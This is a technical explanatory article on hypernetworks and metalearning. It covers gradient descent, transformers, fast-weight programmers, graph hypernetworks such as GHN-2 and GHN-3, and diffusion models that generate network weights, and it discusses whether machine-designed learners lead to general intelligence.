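# Hypernetworks and metalearning: generating neural networks by machine, and the case that this leads to general intelligence

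## Weights, architectures and learning algorithms

Hypernetworks and metalearning automate part of the design of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from data. People choose almost everything else that makes the network learn, including how its parts connect, what counts as an error and how far an error should move each number. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the adjustable numbers of another network, while metalearning optimises the learning procedure itself over many tasks. Such methods could save experts much trial and error. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) listed more than fifty components of learning systems, from kinds of memory to the size of each learning step, that researchers might otherwise have to perfect and combine by hand. He argued that an algorithm that learns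 these components could be the faster route to general intelligence.

### A network with two weights

A network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for all the adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) begins with the problem of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and training has to find a θ for which f turns that list into 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat.

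The same formula gives different outputs for the same input when its weights change. For example, f(x; θ) = θ₁x + θ₂ has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂. With θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, the input 3 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. With θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 4, it gives −1 × 3 + 4 = 1.

Now suppose that nobody knows the right weights, and that the data consist of two examples: input 1 should give 3, and input 2 should give 5. Start with both weights at zero, so that both outputs are zero. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network is. A common choice is half the sum of the squared errors,

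J(θ) = ½ Σ (y − f(x; θ))²,

where y is the correct output. Here it comes to ½ (3² + 5²) = 17. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight goes up. In this case it is −13 for θ₁ and −8 for θ₂, so raising either weight lowers the loss.

Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ.

The multiplier ε is the learning rate. With ε = 0.1 the weights become 1.3 and 0.8, the outputs become 2.1 and 3.4, and the loss drops from 17 to about 1.7. Further steps bring the weights towards 2 and 1, which fit both examples exactly. Hanada compares this to letting a ball roll a short way down a hillside in the dark, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball ends in a dip, though in a more complicated landscape it may not be the deepest one.

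Gradient descent finds the weights but not its own learning rate, which a person chose. If ε is 0.3 instead, the first step overshoots. The weights jump to 3.9 and 2.4, the loss rises to about 19, and each further step increases the loss further.

Real training differs from this example mostly in size. A network with many layers needs backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the input. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, which takes far less computation than using all of it. Researchers also set aside some data for testing, since a network could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them and still fail on new ones.

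The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent is the simplest. Adam, a popular alternative, keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each weight its own step size.

Reinforcement learning is used for problems where nobody can supply the correct output. The network chooses actions, such as moves in a game, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Training then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward for a good move may arrive long after the move, so the designer also has to choose a discount factor, a number that sets how much a distant reward counts relative to an immediate one. The discount factor is also on Clune's list.

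### What the architecture fixes

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, and it limits what any choice of weights can achieve. Hanada's notes illustrate this limit with an old example, the perceptron, which is the ancestor of today's networks. The perceptron takes two inputs, computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose each input is 0 or 1. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, the perceptron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With b = −0.5 instead, it computes OR.

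No setting of the perceptron's three numbers makes it compute "one or the other but not both". A perceptron in effect divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates the four possible cases correctly. Gradient descent would therefore never succeed, however long it ran. Adding a second layer solves the problem. Two perceptrons, one computing OR and the other "not both", feed a third that computes AND. This is a change of architecture, and in this case a person has to think of it.

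Adding layers helps only if there is a nonlinear function between them, such as the perceptron's jump from 0 to 1. Without one, two layers are algebraically equivalent to a single layer. The choice of nonlinear function is also a design decision.

### Transformers and language models

The architecture behind today's language models is the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which lets the treatment of each word in a text depend on the other words. The network first represents every word as a list of numbers, a vector. It multiplies each vector by three matrices of weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process one word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the text. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores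 into positive proportions that add up to one, and the output is the sum of all the values in those proportions. In matrix form,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words and d is the length of a key.

Hanada illustrates this with invented numbers for a text about the discovery of the structure of DNA. If the text names only Crick, Watson and Wilkins, the output for "Crick" draws 34% on Crick's own value, 31% on Watson's and 20% on Wilkins's. If Rosalind Franklin's name is added, those shares fall to 28%, 25% and 17%, and hers contributes 17%. The proportions change with the text, but the three weight matrices stay fixed after training. A transformer runs several such operations side by side, so "Franklin" can connect with DNA in one and with the hundred-dollar bill in another. It then passes the results through a small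 ordinary network and repeats the whole process over many layers.

A language model is a network, now almost always a transformer, that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be parts of words.) Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The text itself contains the correct answers, so no one has to label the data. To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. The model learns more than grammar from this training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web documents without instructing it to translate, and Hanada explains that it still learned to translate a little because scattered passages in those documents give a phrase in both French and English. Developers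 usually then train the model further, with methods that include reinforcement learning in which human judgements supply the reward.

### Three things a machine could generate

The weights, the update rule and the architecture are separate objects, and a machine could in principle produce any of them in place of the usual method. The update rule determines how experience changes the weights. In ordinary training, it is the optimiser with its settings.

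| | The two-weight example | The 2017 transformer | What ordinarily settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ₁ and θ₂ | The entries of the query, key and value matrices and of the other layers | Training on data |
| Update rule | Subtract 0.1 times the gradient | Adam, with a learning rate that rises for 4,000 steps and then falls | People |
| Architecture | One multiplication, one addition | Two stacks of six layers, eight attention operations side by side, vectors of length 512 | People |

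The settings in the lower two rows came out of long experimentation. A footnote in the transformer paper credits one author with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Whether to learn a part or design it can be a matter of taste. To mark the order of words, Vaswani and colleagues tried both numbers that the network learned and fixed sine and cosine waves. The results were nearly identical, and the team kept the waves, guessing that they might work better on texts longer than any in training.

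Gradient descent cannot simply be used to choose the other items in the table. It needs quantities that can change by tiny amounts, and a network can have six or seven layers but not 6.01. A learning rate can change by tiny amounts, but its full effect shows only after training ends, so testing each value may require a training run.

Large models still rely on a few standard optimisers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the disclosed optimisers used to train the leading language models, and all are variants of Adam or of a newer rule named Muon. Companies that have not disclosed their optimisers may use others. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of weights at once, so that no single direction of change dominates the step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first serious challenger to AdamW, the version of Adam that had been the default for nearly a decade, and names GLM-5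 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Muon's proponents claim that it reaches the same loss in about half the steps.

Whether Muon is better than AdamW depends on whether they are given the same data or the same training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the two on small language and vision models. Given the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. Given the same training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of that time. Careless tuning also hurt Muon's performance more. With a single randomly drawn group of settings, the expected shortfall in performance was 13.66%, against 7.52% for AdamW. The models were small and ran on one accelerator chip, so the figures may not carry over to the largest training runs. They do show why it is hard to design a good update rule by hand, and that anyone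 who wants a machine to find a better one must first decide what counts as better.

### What "general intelligence" means

Here, general intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI about as capable as humans, or more so, across the range of human intellectual tasks. This working definition is disputed. Clune declines to define the term beyond "as smart or smarter than humans", and notes that others have discussed the definition many times without settling it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in circulation two decades ago.

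Some definitions are more specific. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026), defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted human intelligence tests in ten areas. Each area counts for a tenth of the total, so a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still score low.

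The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang suggested that AGI had arrived with the model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Part of the trouble is that the term "AGI" combines two separate scales, generality and capability. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman and narrow, with the first large language models, which were general and not very good, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from the same month.

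Which route leads to AGI first depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. If he is right, people reached AGI before machine-designed learners did, using architectures and update rules that were largely designed by hand. The test of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves more room for machine-designed learners. GPT-4 scored 27% on it and GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored 57%. GPT-5 is no longer current, and the total will have changed since. But both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which they would need to do to keep learning after training. That is a fault in how they learn more than in what they know.

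## What a hypernetwork is

A hypernetwork is a neural network that computes the weights of another network, called the main network. Gradient descent would otherwise adjust those weights directly. Because the hypernetwork computes them, the weights can differ between layers, tasks or users without a separate training run for each.

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, give the usual definition:

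θ_z = g_φ(z), ŷ = f(x; θ_z).

Here f is the main network, x its input and ŷ its output. The hypernetwork g has its own weights, φ (phi), and takes a conditioning input, z, which determines the weights it generates. Training changes only φ. The main network's weights can be computed from φ and z, so they don't have to be stored.

*A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of z: descriptions of a task, the data that the main network has to process, and random noise. When z is noise, each draw produces a different main network, and how much the outputs of several such networks differ is a rough measure of uncertainty.

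Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues study prediction from incomplete data, such as diagnosing a patient from whichever medical tests they have had. Twenty possible tests allow 2²⁰ combinations, over a million, which is too many to train a separate classifier for each. Their hypernetwork takes the list of available measurements as z and generates a classifier for that combination. It ranked first or second on their benchmarks, and did better than earlier methods on combinations absent from training.

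### One training step

The smallest possible hypernetwork has one parameter, a, and its main network has one weight, w:

w = a·z, y = w·x.

Suppose that a = 0.5, z = 2 and x = 3, and that the correct output is 6. The hypernetwork produces w = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the main network outputs 1 × 3 = 3. If the loss is half the squared error, it comes to ½(6 − 3)² = 4.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output, where the gradient of the loss is −3. Since y is three times w, the gradient for w is −3 × 3 = −9. Ordinary training would now update w, but here w is computed from a, so the calculation goes back one more stage. Since w is twice a, the gradient for a is −9 × 2 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, a rises by 0.18 to 0.68. The weight becomes 1.36, the output 4.08 and the loss about 1.84.

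The step also changes the weights for every other z. For z = 1, w has gone from 0.5 to 0.68. If 0.5 was the right weight for that task, training on one task has made the weight for another worse. No single value of a works for both tasks, because one needs a = 1 and the other a = 0.5. A slightly larger hypernetwork, w = a·z + b, gives the right weight for both with a = 1.5 and b = −1.

This coupling is also why a hypernetwork may produce good weights for a z that was not in its training data. If the right weights vary in a regular way with z, an example from one task also improves the weights for tasks with similar z. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues point out that a trained network cannot give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs, so the hypernetwork has to compromise if the right weights change abruptly between similar values of z. They therefore train a separate encoder that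 places combinations of measurements close together when similar classifiers suit them.

In the example above, z multiplies x. If the main network instead received z as another input, which would be simpler, a linear layer could only add a multiple of z to a multiple of x. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues cite a theorem by Galanti and Wolf on how this choice affects the main network's size. Let x have m₁ dimensions and z have m₂, let ε be the largest acceptable error, and let r measure the smoothness of the function to be learned. A main network with generated weights can reach that error with a size of order ε^(−m₁/r), while one that receives z as an input needs a size of at least order ε^(−(m₁+m₂)). If ε = 0.1, r = 1, and x and z have two dimensions each, those orders are 100 and 10,000. The theorem compares only the main networks and doesn't count the size of the hypernetwork.

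### Fewer parameters, less freedom

Suppose a main network has twenty layers, each a 100-by-100 matrix. Training it directly means finding 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 weights. A linear hypernetwork could instead generate the layers one at a time, each from its own label of four numbers. It needs four multipliers and a constant for each of the 10,000 entries in a layer, which makes 50,000 parameters. The twenty labels, which are also adjusted in training, add 80, for a total of 50,080, about a quarter of the original number.

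The price is that every layer now has the form

W = B + z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + z₃M₃ + z₄M₄,

with the same five matrices B, M₁, M₂, M₃ and M₄ throughout. Only four numbers distinguish one layer from another, instead of 10,000. For a network of five layers this would be no restriction, because any five matrices fit the formula. But it would be no saving either, with 50,020 parameters against 50,000. The saving begins at the sixth layer, and so does the loss of freedom.

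In *Hypernetworks* (2016), Ha, Dai and Le measured this loss on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One hypernetwork generated 36 layers of an image classifier, using labels of 64 numbers. The parameter count fell from 2.236 million to 148,000, and the error rate rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. They suggest the error rose because early and late layers pick out different kinds of features and need different filters. They did not test an ordinary network of 148,000 parameters, so their results don't show whether the hypernetwork is better than a smaller network trained directly. The main network still does all of its arithmetic, so the hypernetwork reduces only the number of parameters to train and store.

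### Too many outputs

The sums look much worse if a hypernetwork outputs all the weights at once. Its last layer has to connect each of its m internal numbers with each of the n weights, which takes m × n parameters. For the 200,000 weights above and m = 100, that is 20 million. Deutsch (2018), in *Generating Neural Networks With Neural Networks*, generated every weight of a small classifier of handwritten digits from 300 random numbers. The classifier had 20,018 weights and the hypernetwork 633,640 parameters, about 32 times as many, even though Deutsch reused parts of it. (He wanted a varied supply of classifiers, not a compressed one.)

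One remedy is to generate the weights in chunks, running the same hypernetwork once per chunk with a different label each time. With chunks of 1,000 weights, the last layer in the example shrinks from 20 million multipliers to 100,000, and the hypernetwork runs 200 times. The chunk boundaries may fall in the middle of a layer. Alternatively, each run can produce one component, such as a layer or a filter. Chauhan and colleagues note that the output must then be large enough for the largest component, so some of the numbers go unused for smaller ones. The 2025 paper *Hyper-Transforming Latent Diffusion Models* treats generating complete weight lists as a bottleneck for both training and capacity, and uses a transformer to produce the chunks.

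Ha and colleagues combined a short label with reuse of parameters within a layer. In a test on handwritten digits, they generated a layer of 12,544 weights from a label of four numbers. A direct linear map would have needed 4 × 12,544 = 50,176 multipliers. They instead split the layer into sixteen slices of 784 weights. A first stage with 320 parameters turned the label into sixteen codes of four numbers each, and a second stage turned each code into a slice, using the same 3,920 parameters each time. With this hypernetwork of 4,240 parameters, accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training.

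Another remedy is to have the hypernetwork output two thin matrices whose product is the large one, which is then called low-rank. A 100-by-2 matrix times a 2-by-100 matrix fills all 10,000 entries from only 400 numbers. Such a product can express few of the possible matrices, so researchers usually add it as a correction to existing weights. This correction is called an adapter, and it is what hypernetworks for language models usually generate. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift from generating whole small networks to generating modules and corrections for large ones.

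### Why hypernetworks are hard to train

Training starts from random weights, and their typical size matters. Each output of an ordinary layer with d inputs is a sum of d products of a weight and an input, so its variance is d times the variance of the weights times that of the inputs. Standard recipes give the weights a variance of 1/d so that signals don't grow or fade as they pass through the layers.

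In *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks*, Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023) calculated the effect of applying such a recipe to a hypernetwork. If the label has k numbers, the recipe gives the hypernetwork's own weights a variance of 1/k. With labels of variance 1, the generated weights also have variance 1, but the main network needs 1/d. In the network of twenty 100-by-100 layers, the variance of the signal would grow a hundredfold at each layer, or by a factor of 10⁴⁰ overall. The correct variance for the hypernetwork's weights in this example is 1/(dk), or 1/400. A related recipe, which counts a layer's outputs instead of its inputs, tends to make the signal die away. Chang and colleagues report that their corrected recipes gave steadier weights, lower training loss and faster convergence.

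Hypernetworks had still worked before this. Chang and colleagues looked through published code and found that most people relied on Adam, which adjusts for the size of the gradients. Adam hides the problem in small models, but it can't help if the loss at the first step is too large for the computer to represent. *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that default recipes fail. It proposes a simpler fix, which is to choose one good set of starting weights for the main network and have the hypernetwork initially output that set for every task.

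Even with good starting values, examples with different conditioning inputs can pull φ in opposite directions, so that their gradients cancel. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues began training with only a few conditioning inputs in each batch and raised the learning rate gradually. In 2024, Chauhan and colleagues still considered the choice of starting values far from settled, and they advised using an ordinary network wherever one is sufficient.

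### From fast weights to hypernetworks

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a network that programs another network in 1991 and 1992. A "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, reads a sequence of inputs and changes the weights of a "fast" network at every step. In one version, the slow network outputs two vectors, a and b, and the fast weights change by their outer product, the matrix that contains every product of an entry of a with an entry of b:

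W → W + a bᵀ.

Two vectors of length 100 thus alter all 10,000 entries of a matrix, which is already a low-rank solution to the output-size problem. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces the general idea of context-dependent weights to work from 1981. It claims that before 1991 no network had learned by gradient descent to compute such changes quickly. Schmidhuber is judging his own priority there, but Ha and colleagues also credit him with the concept, and add that the early experiments were small.

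HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues published in 2009, came from research on evolution. It assigns every neuron of the main network a position in space. A small network takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, which makes regular patterns such as symmetry easy to produce. HyperNEAT finds the small network by mutation and selection instead of gradient descent. Clune, who later proposed AI-generating algorithms, used it to evolve gaits for four-legged robots. According to Ha and colleagues, most results from this family of methods were small in scale, perhaps because the methods were slow.

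Ha, Dai and Le, then at Google Brain, introduced the name "hypernetwork" in 2016 and trained both networks together by gradient descent. The image experiments above used their static version, in which each layer has a fixed label. Their dynamic version was for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and normally apply the same weights at every step. A smaller recurrent network ran alongside the main one and modified its weights during the sequence.

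The dynamic version gave the stronger results. One test was predicting the next character of a text, scored in bits per character (lower is better). A standard recurrent network called an LSTM scored 1.312 with 4.25 million parameters, and the version with a hypernetwork scored 1.265 with 4.91 million. An ordinary LSTM with 6.57 million parameters reached only 1.306, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. Layer normalisation, a hand-designed formula that rescales a layer's signals to a standard mean and variance, did almost as well as the hypernetwork, at 1.267. The hypernetwork clearly beat layer normalisation on handwriting. In English-to-French translation, it raised the score of Google's system from 38.95 to 40.03 on a measure of overlap with human translations, still below the 40.35 that a combination of eight ordinary networks had scored.

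Transformers soon overtook recurrent networks in language, and hypernetworks became a specialised tool. The review by Chauhan and colleagues covers fifty applications. In continual learning, for instance, where a network learns tasks one after another, a hypernetwork keeps a label for each task and produces weights from it. Training penalises changes to the weights it produces for old labels, so it needs no stored data from the old tasks. In federated learning, where many devices train together without pooling their data, a central hypernetwork generates a separate model for each device. Graph hypernetworks take a graph of a network's architecture and produce weights for it.

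### Rescaling, experts and attention

The dynamic version of 2016 is a borderline case of the definition. Generating complete matrices at every step took too much memory, so Ha and colleagues kept one ordinary matrix and had the hypernetwork multiply each of its rows by a number. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that this differs from generating a new matrix. Multiplying a row by a number is equivalent to multiplying its output by that number. If a row is (2, 1) and the input is (3, 4), the output is 10, and doubling either the row or the output gives 20. Ha and colleagues used this equivalence to save computation, so the system that produced their best-known results only rescales the outputs of an ordinary layer.

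If rescaling counts as generating weights, many older designs are hypernetworks. An LSTM has gates, which are small learned layers that compute numbers between 0 and 1 from the input and multiply the LSTM's memory by them. These numbers can be seen as the diagonal of a generated weight matrix. Plain layer normalisation doesn't qualify, because its scale is set by a fixed formula rather than a learned network.

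A mixture of experts is a layer, common in large language models, with several subnetworks and a small router that decides how much each contributes. If the experts are plain matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, and the router gives them shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

p₁W₁x + p₂W₂x + … = (p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + …)x.

The right-hand side is a layer whose generated matrix is a mixture of fixed matrices, much like those in the twenty-layer example. So a mixture of linear experts is effectively a hypernetwork. Real experts contain nonlinear functions, so mixing their outputs is not the same as mixing their weights. When the router picks just one expert, it can only select from a short list of stored weights, not generate new ones.

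For attention, Schlag and colleagues have an exact result. If we leave out the softmax function, the output for a query q is the sum of all values v, each multiplied by the match between its key k and the query:

Σ v (k · q) = (Σ v kᵀ) q = W q.

The bracket is a matrix, and each new word adds one outer product to it, W → W + v kᵀ. This is Schmidhuber's fast-weight update from the early 1990s in different notation. The trained matrices that produce queries, keys and values correspond to φ, the preceding text is z, and W is the generated weight matrix. The "linear transformers" used in practice replace softmax with a simpler function, and for them the equivalence holds up to a normalising factor.

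Suppose W, used as a memory, stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 7 under (0, 1). W is then (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. If 9 is then stored under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), W becomes (10.4, 14.2), and the query (1, 0) returns 10.4 instead of 5. With keys of length d, W can hold at most d associations without interference, and a long text soon exceeds that limit. Schlag and colleagues therefore proposed that the network first look up what W already returns for the new key, and then write only a fraction of the difference between that and the new value. Before the third value is stored, W returns 8.6 for its key, so the difference is only 0.4. Writing the full difference makes W equal to (5.24, 7.32), which returns 9 for the new key and 5.24 for the first. This correction is one step of gradient descent on the error for the new pair, which is one reason researchers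 also interpret attention as a form of learning.

Standard attention keeps the softmax, and then no single matrix W works for every query. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, found a different reading that covers this case too. For any two words, each of the transformer's parallel attention operations, or heads, gives a score s_h, and each has its own fixed matrix M_h for processing the word that it attends to. What one word passes to another is therefore

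(s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + …)x.

The list of scores acts as a short label that selects a linear operation for that pair of words. The 2017 transformer has eight heads, so each label has eight numbers.

Schug and colleagues also tested whether the labels carry useful information, since the algebra alone would only be a change of notation. They used abstract reasoning problems that combined familiar subtasks in unfamiliar ways. The labels predicted which subtasks the network was performing, even on new combinations, so the network was reusing labels it had learned in training. Making a linear form of attention more like a hypernetwork improved performance on new combinations. This supports the idea that generated operations help a transformer recombine what it has learned, at least on small artificial tasks.

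### What turns on the definition

If every transformer contains hypernetworks, the claim that hypernetworks could lead to general intelligence is very weak, because any general intelligence built from transformers would confirm it. The success of language models would also be weak evidence for machine-designed learners, because people designed attention by hand. The claim is only interesting for a narrower class of hypernetworks, which output a network that someone can save and use without the hypernetwork.

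Attention does not normally produce such a network, because a linear transformer builds its matrix W for one text and starts a new one for the next. A hypernetwork that turned an experience into lasting weights would address the failure of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tests for this kind of lasting result on ARC-1D, a set of one-dimensional pattern puzzles. A hypernetwork receives a few demonstrations of a transformation and generates a specialist network that applies it. The experiment then fixes the specialist's weights and tests it on other puzzles with the same transformation. Average accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the original puzzle's question, so the weights had captured something of the rule and not only the answer to one puzzle, though the set has only fourteen transformations.

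## Predicting or sampling the weights of whole networks

For ARC-1D, a hypernetwork generated small specialist networks for narrow puzzles. If a machine could also generate every weight of a large, ordinary network, nobody would have to train that network. Some researchers have trained hypernetworks to predict good weights from a description of an architecture. Others have trained generative models, the kind of system used to produce images, on collections of trained networks to produce more of them.

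### From an architecture to its weights

A graph hypernetwork takes an architecture, in the form of a graph, as its conditioning input. Each node is an operation, such as an addition or a convolution (a layer that slides small filters over an image), and each arrow shows where an operation's output goes. In *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021) improved an earlier design and named the result GHN-2.

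GHN-2 gives every node a state, a list of 32 numbers that at first encodes only the type of operation and the shape of its weights. It then visits the nodes in the order data would flow through the network. At each node, a small learned network turns the states of the preceding nodes into messages, and GHN-2 uses their sum to update the node's state. It then repeats the process in reverse order. Because messages weaken along a chain of hundreds of operations, GHN-2 also links nodes up to 50 steps apart and divides those messages by the distance. After both passes, a convolution's state depends on the operations before and after it as well as on its own shape.

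A decoder turns each state into weights. In GHN-2 it always produces a block of 64 × 64 × 16 × 16 numbers, about a million, and cuts out a piece to fit the layer. A convolution with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 filters needs 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 of them. A layer with 512 input and 512 output channels is too big for the block, so the decoder fills it with 64 copies of the same piece.

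Training minimises the total loss over many architectures a and many labelled images (x, y):

Σ L(f(x; a, g_φ(a)), y).

Each step samples eight architectures, generates weights for them, measures their errors on a batch of images, and sends the gradient back through the generated weights to φ. No architecture has to be trained separately. Knyazev and colleagues generated a million architectures, called DeepNets-1M, by randomly combining fifteen types of operation. They also rescaled the generated weights in each layer to address the problem with signal size that Chang and colleagues had found. Without the rescaling, average accuracy on unusual architectures fell from 56.8% to 47.1%.

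GHN-2's weights gave an average accuracy of 66.9% on CIFAR-10 across 500 architectures that were not in its training set. Gradient descent reached 69.2% after five epochs (passes through the training images) and 88.5% after fifty. ImageNet is a harder test, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With GHN-2's weights, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 27.2% of the time, compared with 25.6% after 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Those steps took about half an hour on a graphics processor, while GHN-2 took a third of a second.

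GHN-2 did much worse on architectures in common use. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 24 million weights, scored 58.6% on CIFAR-10 with predicted weights, compared with 93.5% after ordinary training. On ImageNet its top-five accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 92.9%. A small vision transformer with predicted weights scored 11.4% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% that guessing would give.

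### A head start that fades

*Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (Knyazev, Hwang and Lacoste-Julien, 2023) introduced the successor, GHN-3. The paper replaced the node-by-node sweeps with a transformer that processes all the nodes at once, and enlarged the hypernetwork from 2.3 million parameters to 654 million, but kept the same million training architectures. Larger versions generally predicted better weights. Still, on 74 architectures from the PyTorch software library, GHN-3's weights beat a single epoch of ordinary training in only 5% of cases.

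They were more useful as a starting point. After one epoch of training, 55 of the 74 networks did better from predicted weights than from random ones, by 12.3 percentage points on average. Knyazev and colleagues then trained three architectures for 90 epochs, with these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Architecture | Starting weights | 1 epoch | 45 epochs | 90 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 20.6% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
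| ResNet-50 | GHN-3 | 35.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Random | 19.7% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-152 | GHN-3 | 34.3% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| Swin-T | Random | 18.4% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Swin-T | GHN-3 | 27.1% | 73.7% | 76.4% |

By the end of training, the lead had almost disappeared for the two ResNets, and only Swin-T, a small vision transformer, kept a noticeable gain. Part of the lead at 45 epochs may also come from the learning rate, because for the ResNets the team tried several starting rates with GHN-3's weights but only one standard rate with random weights.

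The head start also took a lot of computing to produce. Training the largest GHN-3 took 4.8 days on eight processors, while a ResNet-50 takes about 0.4 days on four, so training the hypernetwork used roughly as much computing as training 24 ResNet-50s. If its weights saved a tenth of every later training run, 240 networks of that size would have to use them before the savings matched the computing spent on the hypernetwork. Knyazev and colleagues reply that they train it only once and release it to everyone, which could help groups that lack the resources for long training runs. Predicted weights do help somewhat when data are scarce. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 reached 61.6% accuracy from random weights and 72.9% from GHN-3's, though full training on ImageNet beforehand gave 88.7%.

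Comparing weights across architectures suggests why the predictions fall short. Knyazev and colleagues measured how much layers of the same shape differ between networks, on a scale where 0 means the weights point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated. For one common shape, the average was 0.92 among fully trained networks and 0.31 among predicted ones. For a common type of first layer, the averages were 0.39 and 0.0002, so GHN-3 predicted practically the same first layer for every network that had one of that shape. It seems to have learned good generic layers, which training still has to adapt to one another.

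The copied pieces can give two neurons identical incoming and outgoing weights. These neurons then get identical gradients, so gradient descent can never make them differ. Knyazev and colleagues therefore had to add a little random noise to the weights before training.

Later work extended the method to language models. *LoGAH* (2024) trains graph hypernetworks on small versions of GPT-2 and vision transformers, then uses them to predict weights for larger versions with up to 774 million parameters.

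### Neurons have no fixed order

A generative model of weights learns from already trained networks. In diffusion, the method behind many image generators, developers add random noise to the training examples and train a network to remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new example in many small steps. The procedure doesn't require the examples to be images, so they could also be sets of network weights.

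But a pixel has a fixed place in a picture, and a neuron inside a network does not. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁x) + v₂ max(0, w₂x),

and set w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. For x = 3 the first neuron contributes 3 and the second nothing. For x = −3 it is the other way round, so the network computes the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and the function is the same. The average of the two settings, however, has w₁ = w₂ = 0, and its output is zero for every input.

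Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and two such layers have about 13 trillion combinations. Independent training runs arrive at different orders by chance. A generative model that treats the weights as a plain list has to learn all these versions as if they were different networks, and a blend of two good ones may be useless. Graph hypernetworks avoid this problem because they learn from the errors of the networks they generate, so they can use any one order consistently.

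Builders of generative models have mostly worked around the symmetry. Some use the Git Re-Basin algorithm to reorder each network's neurons so that they approximately match those of a reference network, which must have the same architecture. Others save all their examples from a single training run, during which the neurons stay in the same order.

### Copies and averages

In *Neural Network Diffusion*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) took their data from a single training run. They trained an image classifier until it stopped improving, then continued for one more epoch while saving 300 checkpoints (copies of the weights). Their method, p-diff, compresses the checkpoints and trains a diffusion model on the compressed versions. They reported that the generated networks performed as well as the trained ones or better, and were not copies of them.

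*Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022) introduced G.pt, a model that takes a network's current weights, its current loss and a target loss, and outputs new weights. Given a very low target loss, G.pt should therefore replace a whole training run with a single update. It learned from millions of checkpoints of small networks, saved during tens of thousands of training runs.

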